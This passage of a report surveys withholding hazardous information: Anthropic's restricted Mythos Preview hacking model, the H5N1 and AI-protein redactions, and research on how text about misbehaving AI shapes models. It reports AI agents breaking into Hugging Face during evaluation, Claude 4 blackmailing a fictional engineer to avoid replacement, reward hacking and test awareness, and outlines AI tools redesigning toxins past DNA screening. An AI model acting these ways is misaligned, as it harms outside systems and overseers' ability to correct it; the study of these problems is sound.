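Anthropic's original agreements also required its partners to keep their findings within the programme, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. In May, Anthropic began letting them share flaws, tools and advice with regulators, other companies and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. According to Tech Brew, a spokeswoman said partners had initially asked for the confidentiality agreements. They may have wanted to protect their customers from attack or themselves from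 embarrassment, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Companies often use the same software components, so the original rule also made it harder for one defender to warn another.

### Independent tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

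The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. The institute had given the model access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

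With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer version also completed the industrial simulation three times, which is better evidence that the model had improved.

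Anthropic therefore faces a weaker version of the criticism that OpenAI received. It had as much to gain from publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. But a government institute confirmed that the model could combine many steps into a simulated attack, and maintainers confirmed hundreds of the flaws it found in real software by fixing them. For GPT-2, OpenAI's partners showed that readers believed the text, but nobody showed that this would do much damage.

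### The time before rivals caught up

Anthropic's lead did not last long. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also reached the last stage of the 32-step attack in its best attempts, according to the institute's results as reported by The Decoder. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

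Maintainers were unlikely to fix all the reported flaws in that time. They fixed 532 between 22 May and 2 November, about three a day. At that rate, it would take nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The estimate is crude, because AI systems can help write patches and a few of the flaws matter far more than the rest. But it suggests that the restriction could protect only some software before other companies caught up.

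The reason for delaying Mythos Preview was still better than OpenAI's reason for delaying GPT-2 in 2019. A short delay to GPT-2 could not permanently protect people from fake text, but each serious software flaw that maintainers fixed during the Mythos Preview delay was one fewer for attackers to use later, even after similar models became common.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether withholding a model from the public was enough, according to Business Today's account of an Axios report. Axios had interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Both companies reportedly had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and researchers had not found a reliable way to control how the unreleased models behaved in internal tests. Some employees thought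 they could solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option under consideration was to give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics, without releasing the models' full abilities.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. A secret document does no harm while nobody sees it, but a company that withholds a model usually keeps using it. If the model can write and run programs, it may damage the company's own systems or reach outside computers. Restricting access prevents outsiders from misusing the model, but it doesn't control what the model does while employees test it.

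The Axios report linked unreleased models to the hacking of Hugging Face that summer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July while being evaluated for their hacking abilities. The agents' actions harmed the public even though the public had no access to them.

Keeping a model internal also removes some of the safeguards that Mythos Preview had. An outside institute can't test a model it has never received, and software maintainers can't use it to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. It had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security before the model had any abilities to contain.

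## Biology papers: bird flu in 2012 and AI-designed proteins in 2025

Biologists argued over withholding dangerous results years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to remove details from papers on bird flu. It reversed itself three months later, partly because nobody had found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study of AI-designed proteins without its most sensitive data, which a nonprofit now holds and gives only to applicants it has vetted.

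### A request to two journals

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The true share may be lower, because the figures leave out people who never saw a doctor. The virus rarely spread between people. In 2011 two research groups reported making forms of it that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for flu in people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

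US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The government had set up this board after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and its members had security clearances, which most scientists lack. The board could advise but had no legal authority to stop publication or require changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

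*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they did so mainly because they thought the risk of deliberate misuse outweighed the benefits of full publication, such as help with vaccines or with monitoring birds for dangerous strains. They also worried, though less at first, that other laboratories might repeat the experiments and have an accident.

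The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still receive the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The recommendation therefore combined redaction with managed access. The journals and the researchers agreed to it, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government first produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them as part of their work.

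*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* exaggerates when it calls the board's request unprecedented in scientific research. In 2005 the US health department asked another journal not to publish a paper on the danger of an attack on the milk supply, and the journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger. Gregory Breit's committee had also withheld physics papers submitted in 1940. It is easier to defend the narrower claim in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* that no one had previously withheld the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of possible misuse.

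### Why the board changed its mind

The plan that *Science* wanted never appeared. It would have required someone to decide which scientists were responsible in every country where bird flu was a threat, send them the details, and keep a record of who had them. Ken Berns, a virologist on the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

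Opposition to the redaction was also growing abroad. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers, with more information about how easily the viruses spread. In March the board recommended publishing both in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

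The board had two reasons for its reversal. According to Holtcamp, the members generally agreed that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. If so, the reversal was an ordinary correction, which the board could make because it had seen the complete papers. Berns's explanation is more troubling. It means the board supported publishing the details partly because no system existed for distributing them to a limited group. A board that can recommend only full publication or an unworkable redaction will sometimes recommend publishing a paper it would rather restrict.

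Redacting the papers without a system for distributing the redacted details would have been worse for defenders, as it was with the 2013 botulinum paper. Countries with infected poultry had a particular interest in the bird flu results, and a purely American system for deciding who could see them would have caused resentment. Holtcamp notes that such a system might also have undermined cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

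### The researchers' pause

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on any research that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They defended their work as safe and important, but said that governments and scientists needed time to discuss it. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year.

A pause can prevent new hazards, which redacting existing results cannot do, and it is easier to reverse than publication. But the researchers who wanted to continue decided when to resume. Epstein reports that three of the leading flu researchers called for an end to the pause when the conditions for resuming had "been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. The original group, with one more signatory, then ended the pause.

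Paul Keim, the board's chair, compared the episode to the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for the new technique of recombinant DNA. But Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought that nobody should have done the H5N1 experiments, and that researchers left to regulate themselves would "disregard the public interest". The pause is some evidence against this, since the researchers gave up a year's work without any legal obligation. However, they did so only after a public uproar, so the pause doesn't show that they would have stopped without one.

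### How the papers became famous

The uproar began before the board asked for redactions. At a flu conference, Fouchier announced that a "stupid" experiment had worked and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Reporters soon learned that he had submitted the details to *Science*. *The New York Times* published an editorial warning of "an engineered doomsday".

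By then the news had already reported that such a virus was possible. Redaction could no longer reduce what Bostrom calls the idea hazard, the risk from the general idea, but it could reduce the data hazard, the risk from the specific details. Trying to reduce that risk was reasonable, but the board's request gave journalists a second story, about censorship. The months of argument that followed kept attention on two technical papers that few people outside virology would otherwise have heard of.

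It is hard to say how much of this fame came from the request, because Fouchier's own description of the virus would have made headlines anyway. The alarm also created an attention hazard, since a capable group could have learned from it which virus to study.

The attention helped people who wanted better rules. In 2007 the board had proposed a system for overseeing this kind of research, and according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. The government issued a policy on 29 March 2012, shortly after the board's reversal.

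### Deciding before the experiment

The 2012 policy moved the decision from the journal to the funding agency, because controlling a manuscript's spread is almost impossible once researchers have written it and sent it to colleagues. Agencies had to check proposed and current projects for 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and for seven worrying kinds of result. If a project posed risks that its researchers couldn't reduce to an acceptable level, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse to pay for it.

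A 2013 framework added stricter conditions for H5N1 research that might make the virus more transmissible. Officials above the funding agency had to approve each project, which gave them some independence from the people who wanted to fund it. One of the seven conditions was that the researchers expected to share their findings broadly. This avoided the dilemma of 2011, because the government would not fund a dangerous experiment whose results it would then have to hide. But it depended on predicting the results of experiments, which are often unexpected.

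Checking projects early need not take much work. Holtcamp describes two surveys by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports (about 100) for possible misuse. The other flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations (about a dozen) and cleared all of them after a closer look. Reviewers would therefore have few projects to examine closely, but these figures don't show whether the first screening missed any dangerous ones.

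Journals were less prepared. Bioethicist David Resnik and his colleagues surveyed 400 life science journals, and of the 155 that replied, about 12 had a written policy on research that could be misused. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use", which describes work with both helpful and harmful applications.

Another gap in the American rules was that they covered only research the government paid for, so a private laboratory could do the same experiment without any of these reviews. Epstein says the latest version, from 2024, still has this gap.

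### Proteins that passed the screening

The 2025 study concerned a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Biologists who want to test a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier. Responsible suppliers check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known dangerous proteins and organisms. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it.

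With partners at DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and a biosecurity nonprofit, they expanded the test to 72 proteins and roughly 70,000 redesigned versions. The existing programs' results varied greatly, and some flagged hardly any of the versions judged most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the repaired programs caught an average of 97% of those versions.

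All this took place on computers, and the 97% refers to designs that software predicted would work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said that the risk was real, but that the study hadn't considered whether anyone could make the redesigned proteins. Turning a design into a useful amount of working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire said the finding was something to be aware of but not alarmed about. The test is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the screening than of a danger to the public.

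### Telling the suppliers first

Horvitz and Wittmann showed their first report to two large suppliers and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity official at the White House called the weakness the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The team modelled its response on the emergency teams that deal with such flaws.

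Jacob Beal, a scientist at a company that makes screening software, asked early on whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), the team decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. "There's no point in trying to erect a door behind them," Beal said. This is a sensible test of what secrecy can still achieve, but skill doesn't prove good intentions, so the team still had to judge whom to trust.

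Wittmann recalled that the major screening programs had a first fix within a week or two. The team then worked confidentially for about ten months, testing whether the fix also worked for other proteins. In mid-2024 it told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. A preprint made the work public that December, months after the fix became available.

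This order gave attackers little time to use the published finding against unprepared suppliers. But the repair may not last. On a Microsoft Research podcast, study co-author Tessa Alexanian said that "the clock is ticking" because AI tools are getting better at designing proteins unlike any in nature. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, another co-author, said the tools in the study were already two years old and that he wanted somebody to repeat the test every six months.

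### Deciding what to publish

The repair was quick compared with the argument over publication, which lasted a year and a half to nearly two years by Wittmann's account. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and other experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could reproduce the work and build better defences, while others feared the details would help someone do harm.

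The preprint left out a good deal, and when the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details. Their request was reasonable, because readers need to see the evidence for a flaw to check whether it is real and whether the repair works. Alexanian also found that people who had read many vague warnings about AI and biology thought this study was more convincing because it included data.

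The authors judged each item by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what that person could already do with public tools. They published anything that made little difference, so the final paper included much more than the preprint. They divided the rest into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with the screening results, and the software that produced and tested them.

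According to Horvitz (2025), in *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists can request this material from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign a tier-specific agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

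Alexanian said the aim was to let most applicants in and to be clear about what would keep someone out. IBBIS tells anyone it rejects why, and the applicant can reply. This matters because honest applicants will greatly outnumber dishonest ones, so even a careful committee will mostly refuse people who deserved access. As a hypothetical example, suppose one applicant in 1,000 means harm, and the committee refuses 90% of such people but also 5% of the honest ones. It would then turn away about 55 honest scientists for every dishonest one.

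Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the data and running the scheme indefinitely. This makes IBBIS less dependent on Microsoft than a yearly grant would, since the company can't threaten to stop payments. The agreement allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risks subside, and to hand everything to another trusted organisation if it can no longer do the job. Neither MIRI's 2018 policy nor Conjecture's rules included a plan for who would look after the secrets if the organisation closed.

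The scheme still has weaknesses. IBBIS isn't fully independent, because its technical lead, Alexanian, is also an author of the paper. Rejected applicants appeal to the same organisation that rejected them. Horvitz's account gives no date or test for declassification, so material could stay restricted out of habit long after better AI tools had made it useless to an attacker. A yearly review by people who had no part in the study would help with all three problems.

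Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. He presents the arrangement as an alternative to secrecy, which is a little generous, since most people can't see the withheld data. But they can read the findings, learn that data was withheld, and find out how to request it.

### What had changed since 2012

| | Bird flu papers | Protein design paper |
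|---|---|---|
| When outsiders first weighed the risk | After the authors had submitted the papers | Before the authors wrote the full paper |
| Remedy available at publication | No specific one | Updated screening software |
| Who would hold the withheld details | No agency agreed to | IBBIS |
| Who would choose the recipients | Nobody had settled this | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| Who would pay | Nobody had settled this | IBBIS, from Microsoft's endowment |
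| Outcome | Full publication | A public paper with restricted data |

The protein team had a clear reason to delay publication, because suppliers needed time to update their software. Once they had done so, most of the reason for secrecy was gone. In 2012, no similarly quick fix could protect people from a new flu virus. Health officials could improve surveillance and vaccines, but that work takes years and requires many countries to cooperate, so delaying publication by a few months would have achieved little by itself.

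The protein team also had an easier problem than the bird flu researchers, because its withheld data mainly interest people who build or test screening software, a group small enough for a committee to get to know. The bird flu results were potentially useful to laboratories and health ministries around the world. IBBIS has shown that a journal will accept managed access, but it has not yet shown that the system could handle thousands of urgent requests during an outbreak.

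The 2025 research team kept quiet until it had something useful to tell suppliers, rather than announcing a frightening result and then negotiating over the details in public. If a newspaper had learned of the weakness in the first week, the team might have faced the same pressure as the advisory board.

### Graded access to training data

IBBIS restricts the material from a single paper. Other researchers want similar controls on some of the data used to train AI models in biology. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea in 2025 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. They feared that a model trained on detailed data about dangerous viruses might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

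Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. At successive levels above it, users must also go through a managed system that logs what they do, prove who they are, get approval for their particular project, and, at the top, pass a screening in advance. For the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a "trusted research environment", where they would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that had passed a check.

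There is still little evidence that this scheme would reduce risk. Developers of two biological AI models left out certain virus data during training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as early support for their approach. But they call their levels hypotheses and say the scheme would need revision if models could learn the same things from unrestricted data. It would also cover only newly created data, since nobody can take back what laboratories have already shared.

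Their decision rules are more developed than those in most of the AI cases. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. The board would write definitions clear enough for two reviewers to classify the same data the same way. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, and officials would lift restrictions on data about a virus causing a major outbreak.

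Bloomfield and colleagues chose these features because of past failures. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Conjecture's rules also had no independent appeal process.

A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), also proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data, with regular reviews, and keeping almost all other data open. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, apply the same principle to biological AI tools, with stricter access conditions for riskier tools. This resembles the managed access that AI companies give to their strongest models. Judd (2026), in a memo on US policy, wants the federal government to build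 the infrastructure for managed access, because separate schemes at each agency would leave biological data scattered.

Graded access would also make more work for the scientists who produce the data. Secure research environments are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay for a shared platform, with user fees to help run it. That would cover the hosting, but it wouldn't make up for the citations scientists might lose by vetting applicants instead of posting their data freely. Leo Szilard saw much the same problem in 1940, when he suggested a fund for young physicists who held back their papers.

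Researchers have already objected to access rules for human data. In the spring of 2025, Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, tried to download data from a large study of children's brains and found that the data now came under a federal standard for highly sensitive information. Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that such rules have delayed projects and driven scientists to find workarounds. FABBS (2026), a federation of scientific societies in psychology and neuroscience, complained that a further NIH policy, still in draft, was too broad and treated all data alike, regardless of privacy risk. It asked for tiered controls matched to the risk.

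Those rules protect the privacy of study participants, so controls on pathogen data may not be as disruptive. But the rules show how easily a restriction can extend beyond its purpose. FABBS traces the breadth of the NIH draft to earlier rules against national security threats, which few NIH datasets pose. A scheme for restricting virus data could expand in the same way unless somebody had the power to remove items from it.

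Advocates of graded access haven't agreed on how much data it should cover. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, favours managing access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce for future AI models. She says it is still unclear whether controlling data about human pathogens would be enough or whether other biological data would need controls too. A narrow rule might miss data that could make a model dangerous, while a broad one would burden thousands of scientists whose data pose no threat. Systematically testing models with and without particular kinds of data could help settle this, though the testers would have to decide how much of their results to publish.

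## Writing about dangerous AI that AI models will read

The scientists who want to restrict virus data worry about what a model trained on it could help someone do. Some AI researchers worry that their own writing could also make models trained on it more dangerous. Companies train language models on public text, including papers, forum posts and novels about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. If a model learns from this text how an AI normally behaves, warnings about misbehaving AI could make the misbehaviour more likely. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where "misalignment" means that an AI acts against its developers' intentions.

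Writing about dangerous AI is an unusual information hazard because the danger comes from a machine that learns from the text and then acts. The text doesn't harm its human readers, and few of them could use it to harm anyone else. Much of it is also fiction, which Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes.

### How text could become behaviour

A language model has to learn how different kinds of characters, including AIs, speak and act to predict the next word well during pretraining. In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to turn the model into a helpful assistant. Developers can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a version of this explanation, though Anthropic isn't sure how long it will remain accurate, because developers are doing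 more post-training.

A description alone can change how a model acts. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

An early forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposed leaving out the main alignment forums and machine learning papers. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the broader hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He asked developers to test it and to act quickly if the tests confirmed it. Turner told the publication Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism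 was probably real.

Turner had noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online. He acknowledged other explanations. The predictions may simply have been right, or researchers may look only for the behaviour they expect. A science fiction writer who commented on the article favoured the first explanation, arguing that fictional AIs seek power and avoid shutdown because this would help with almost any goal, and that the same reasoning would apply to a real AI that had never read a novel.

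In January 2025, Anthropic published an early experiment, which the forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* summarises. The researchers trained models of five sizes on documents claiming that Claude often engages in "reward hacking" (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). These documents roughly doubled the largest model's rate of reward hacking, but Anthropic's ordinary post-training cancelled the increase. Documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks reduced the rate.

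During its training, the commercial model Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had trained on published transcripts from that research, and had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

### Varying what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of the hypothesis. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

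The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the researchers had written the artificial documents to match them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
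|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that stories about dangerous AI make models worse is weaker. Misalignment rose from 45% to 51%, but a model choosing at random would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the rise doesn't show that the model had come to prefer misbehaviour. Misalignment didn't rise on the textbook scenarios. Filtering helped, but the filter removed nearly all writing about AI, so the result doesn't show that the frightening parts were responsible.

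Post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added such documents only towards the end of training, the increase in misalignment lasted.

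These models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. The action a model picks in a written scenario may also differ from what it does when it can use a computer.

### Larger models and more training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI, and gave a third copy neither set. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

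The three copies ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both copies that had read the documents did at least as well as the third, and which kind they had read made little difference on most tests. Average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where the model acted on its own. OpenAI suggested that reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well. If so, reading a warning about misbehaving AI might even improve a model's behavior.

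Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion in May. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this largely to post-training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered tasks where the model uses software tools. The paper suggests that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining in those tasks. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, models that started out better aligned than others remained so throughout later training.

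The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic's researchers blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Futurism accused the company of blaming humanity for its model's behaviour. The accusation has some force, because the experiment shows that good stories help but doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail, and Anthropic chose both the training text and the post-training that failed to correct its effects. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a small set of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked very well.

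*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily later training overrides such documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, but this fell to 13% when the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit.

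This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe with uplifting stories, but more reassuring about frightening stories, since a few examples may be enough to override those too. The documents had more influence where the examples gave no guidance, raising compliance from 19% to 53% on two rules that the later examples never covered. That fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail and suggests that public writing matters most in situations the developer did not train for.

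The novelty of the text may matter too. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to cheat would not become misaligned in other ways. The models spoke more favourably of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that training on documents can reliably create a new association but has difficulty replacing an old one. The first description of an unfamiliar danger might therefore have more effect than another essay about a familiar one, which probably changes little.

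### Writing less, or writing elsewhere

One response is to stop publishing new ideas about how AI could go wrong and tell only the people who can act on them. *Consider keeping your threat models private* mostly rejects this option. Researchers outside the major organisations would lose access to ideas they need, and private discussions would miss the contributions a public forum can bring. Developers also have to hear about a danger before they can train against it, and publication is one way to tell them all at once.

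The amount of text needed to change a model's behavior is another reason for calm. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiment, most of the change had appeared after 59 million tokens, or about 44 million words. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day would need 120 years to produce that much. But the Claude 4 transcripts are a reason not to rely on this figure, because they came from a single line of research and described an AI in detail from its own point of view.

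The post recommends privacy only for dangers that nobody has discussed publicly, that are very hard to think of, or that would be especially horrific. This exception would be sensible even if no AI ever read the post, since a person might misuse the same idea.

Other people want to publish more stories about cooperative AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario about dangerous AI, suggested giving an AI a million stories of AIs cooperating with humans, and one organisation received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". Anthropic found that training a model on documents about its intended values improved the results of later training at every scale it tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Developers can generate such text themselves, so novelists do not need to change their plots.

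### Test questions and canary strings

Publishing a test can also make it less useful. If the questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model can recall the answers, and its score no longer measures its ability. A test of behaviour loses value if the model recognises it. According to Transformer, in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while Sonnet 4.5 said so over 80% of the time. The nonprofit Redwood Research thought this was probably because the newer model had encountered such tests in training. Kutasov and colleagues ran their blackmail experiments on models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the scenario.

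A canary string is a unique code that an author puts in a document so that AI developers can find the document and exclude it from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced one in 2022, according to the forum post *Reasons to care about canary strings*. Some later tests included the BIG-bench string within a longer string of their own, so that a search for the original would also find them. Authors have also put canary strings in blog posts about testing AI.

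Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string, so their training data must have contained pages that a complete search for it would have removed. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string. It searches for the test questions themselves, which also catches copies that lack the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considered this the stronger method, while the post's author thought it weaker and wanted Google to use both. Google's filter would miss an essay about misbehaving AI that had a canary string but no test questions. Anthropic's public statements often imply that it does filter by canary string, and the post doesn't explain how the BIG-bench string got into Opus 4.5.

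### Filtering instead of silence

Developers can exclude a text without its author's help. Tice and colleagues used word lists to find writing about AI and removed 9.3% of their pretraining data, which reduced the model's average score on tests of general ability by only about one percentage point. Adding documents about aligned AI worked about as well without the filter as with it, so a developer might not need to filter at all.

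Transformer reports that filtering training data works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic examples. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, a model can also infer a broader character from a combination of documents that are individually harmless. A model that has never read about misbehaving AI may also understand less about what to avoid. Instead of filtering, a developer could label stories as good or bad during training, so that the model learns to recognise bad ones that nobody labelled.

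Even so, filtering training data has far fewer drawbacks than banning discussion. Yudkowsky's ban hid the replies to the basilisk as well as the argument. Filtering keeps material only from a model, whose developer chooses what it trains on, so people can go on publishing warnings, criticising them and correcting their mistakes. It needs no committee to vet readers, unlike graded access to biological data. A forum could also help by showing sensitive posts only to logged-in members, as one commenter on the post about threat models suggested, though this would make the posts harder for newcomers to find.

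Authors still have to trust developers, and they can't check what most companies leave out of their training data. Anthropic has said that it trains Claude on documents about its intended values, and OpenAI has published its disappointing results, but authors can't learn from either account whether a particular essay will be used to train the next model. Companies could easily say whether they filter out documents that contain canary strings and which kinds of writing about AI they exclude. Authors would then know when a canary string is enough to keep an idea out of a model and when they would have to leave the idea unpublished.

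## Company secrecy and who checks it

Readers of an AI company's safety reports also have to trust the company, because they can't tell whether it removed a passage to protect the public, its trade secrets or its reputation. Legislators, researchers and outside evaluators have proposed several ways to show that a redaction is honest. In October 2026, evaluators were still negotiating with the largest companies over who should make the final decision on redactions.

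### Competition and safety

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models, and nobody outside the company could tell how much each reason had contributed. Outsiders can distinguish the two only when they conflict, for example when a company withholds something that has commercial value but no plausible misuse.

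In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

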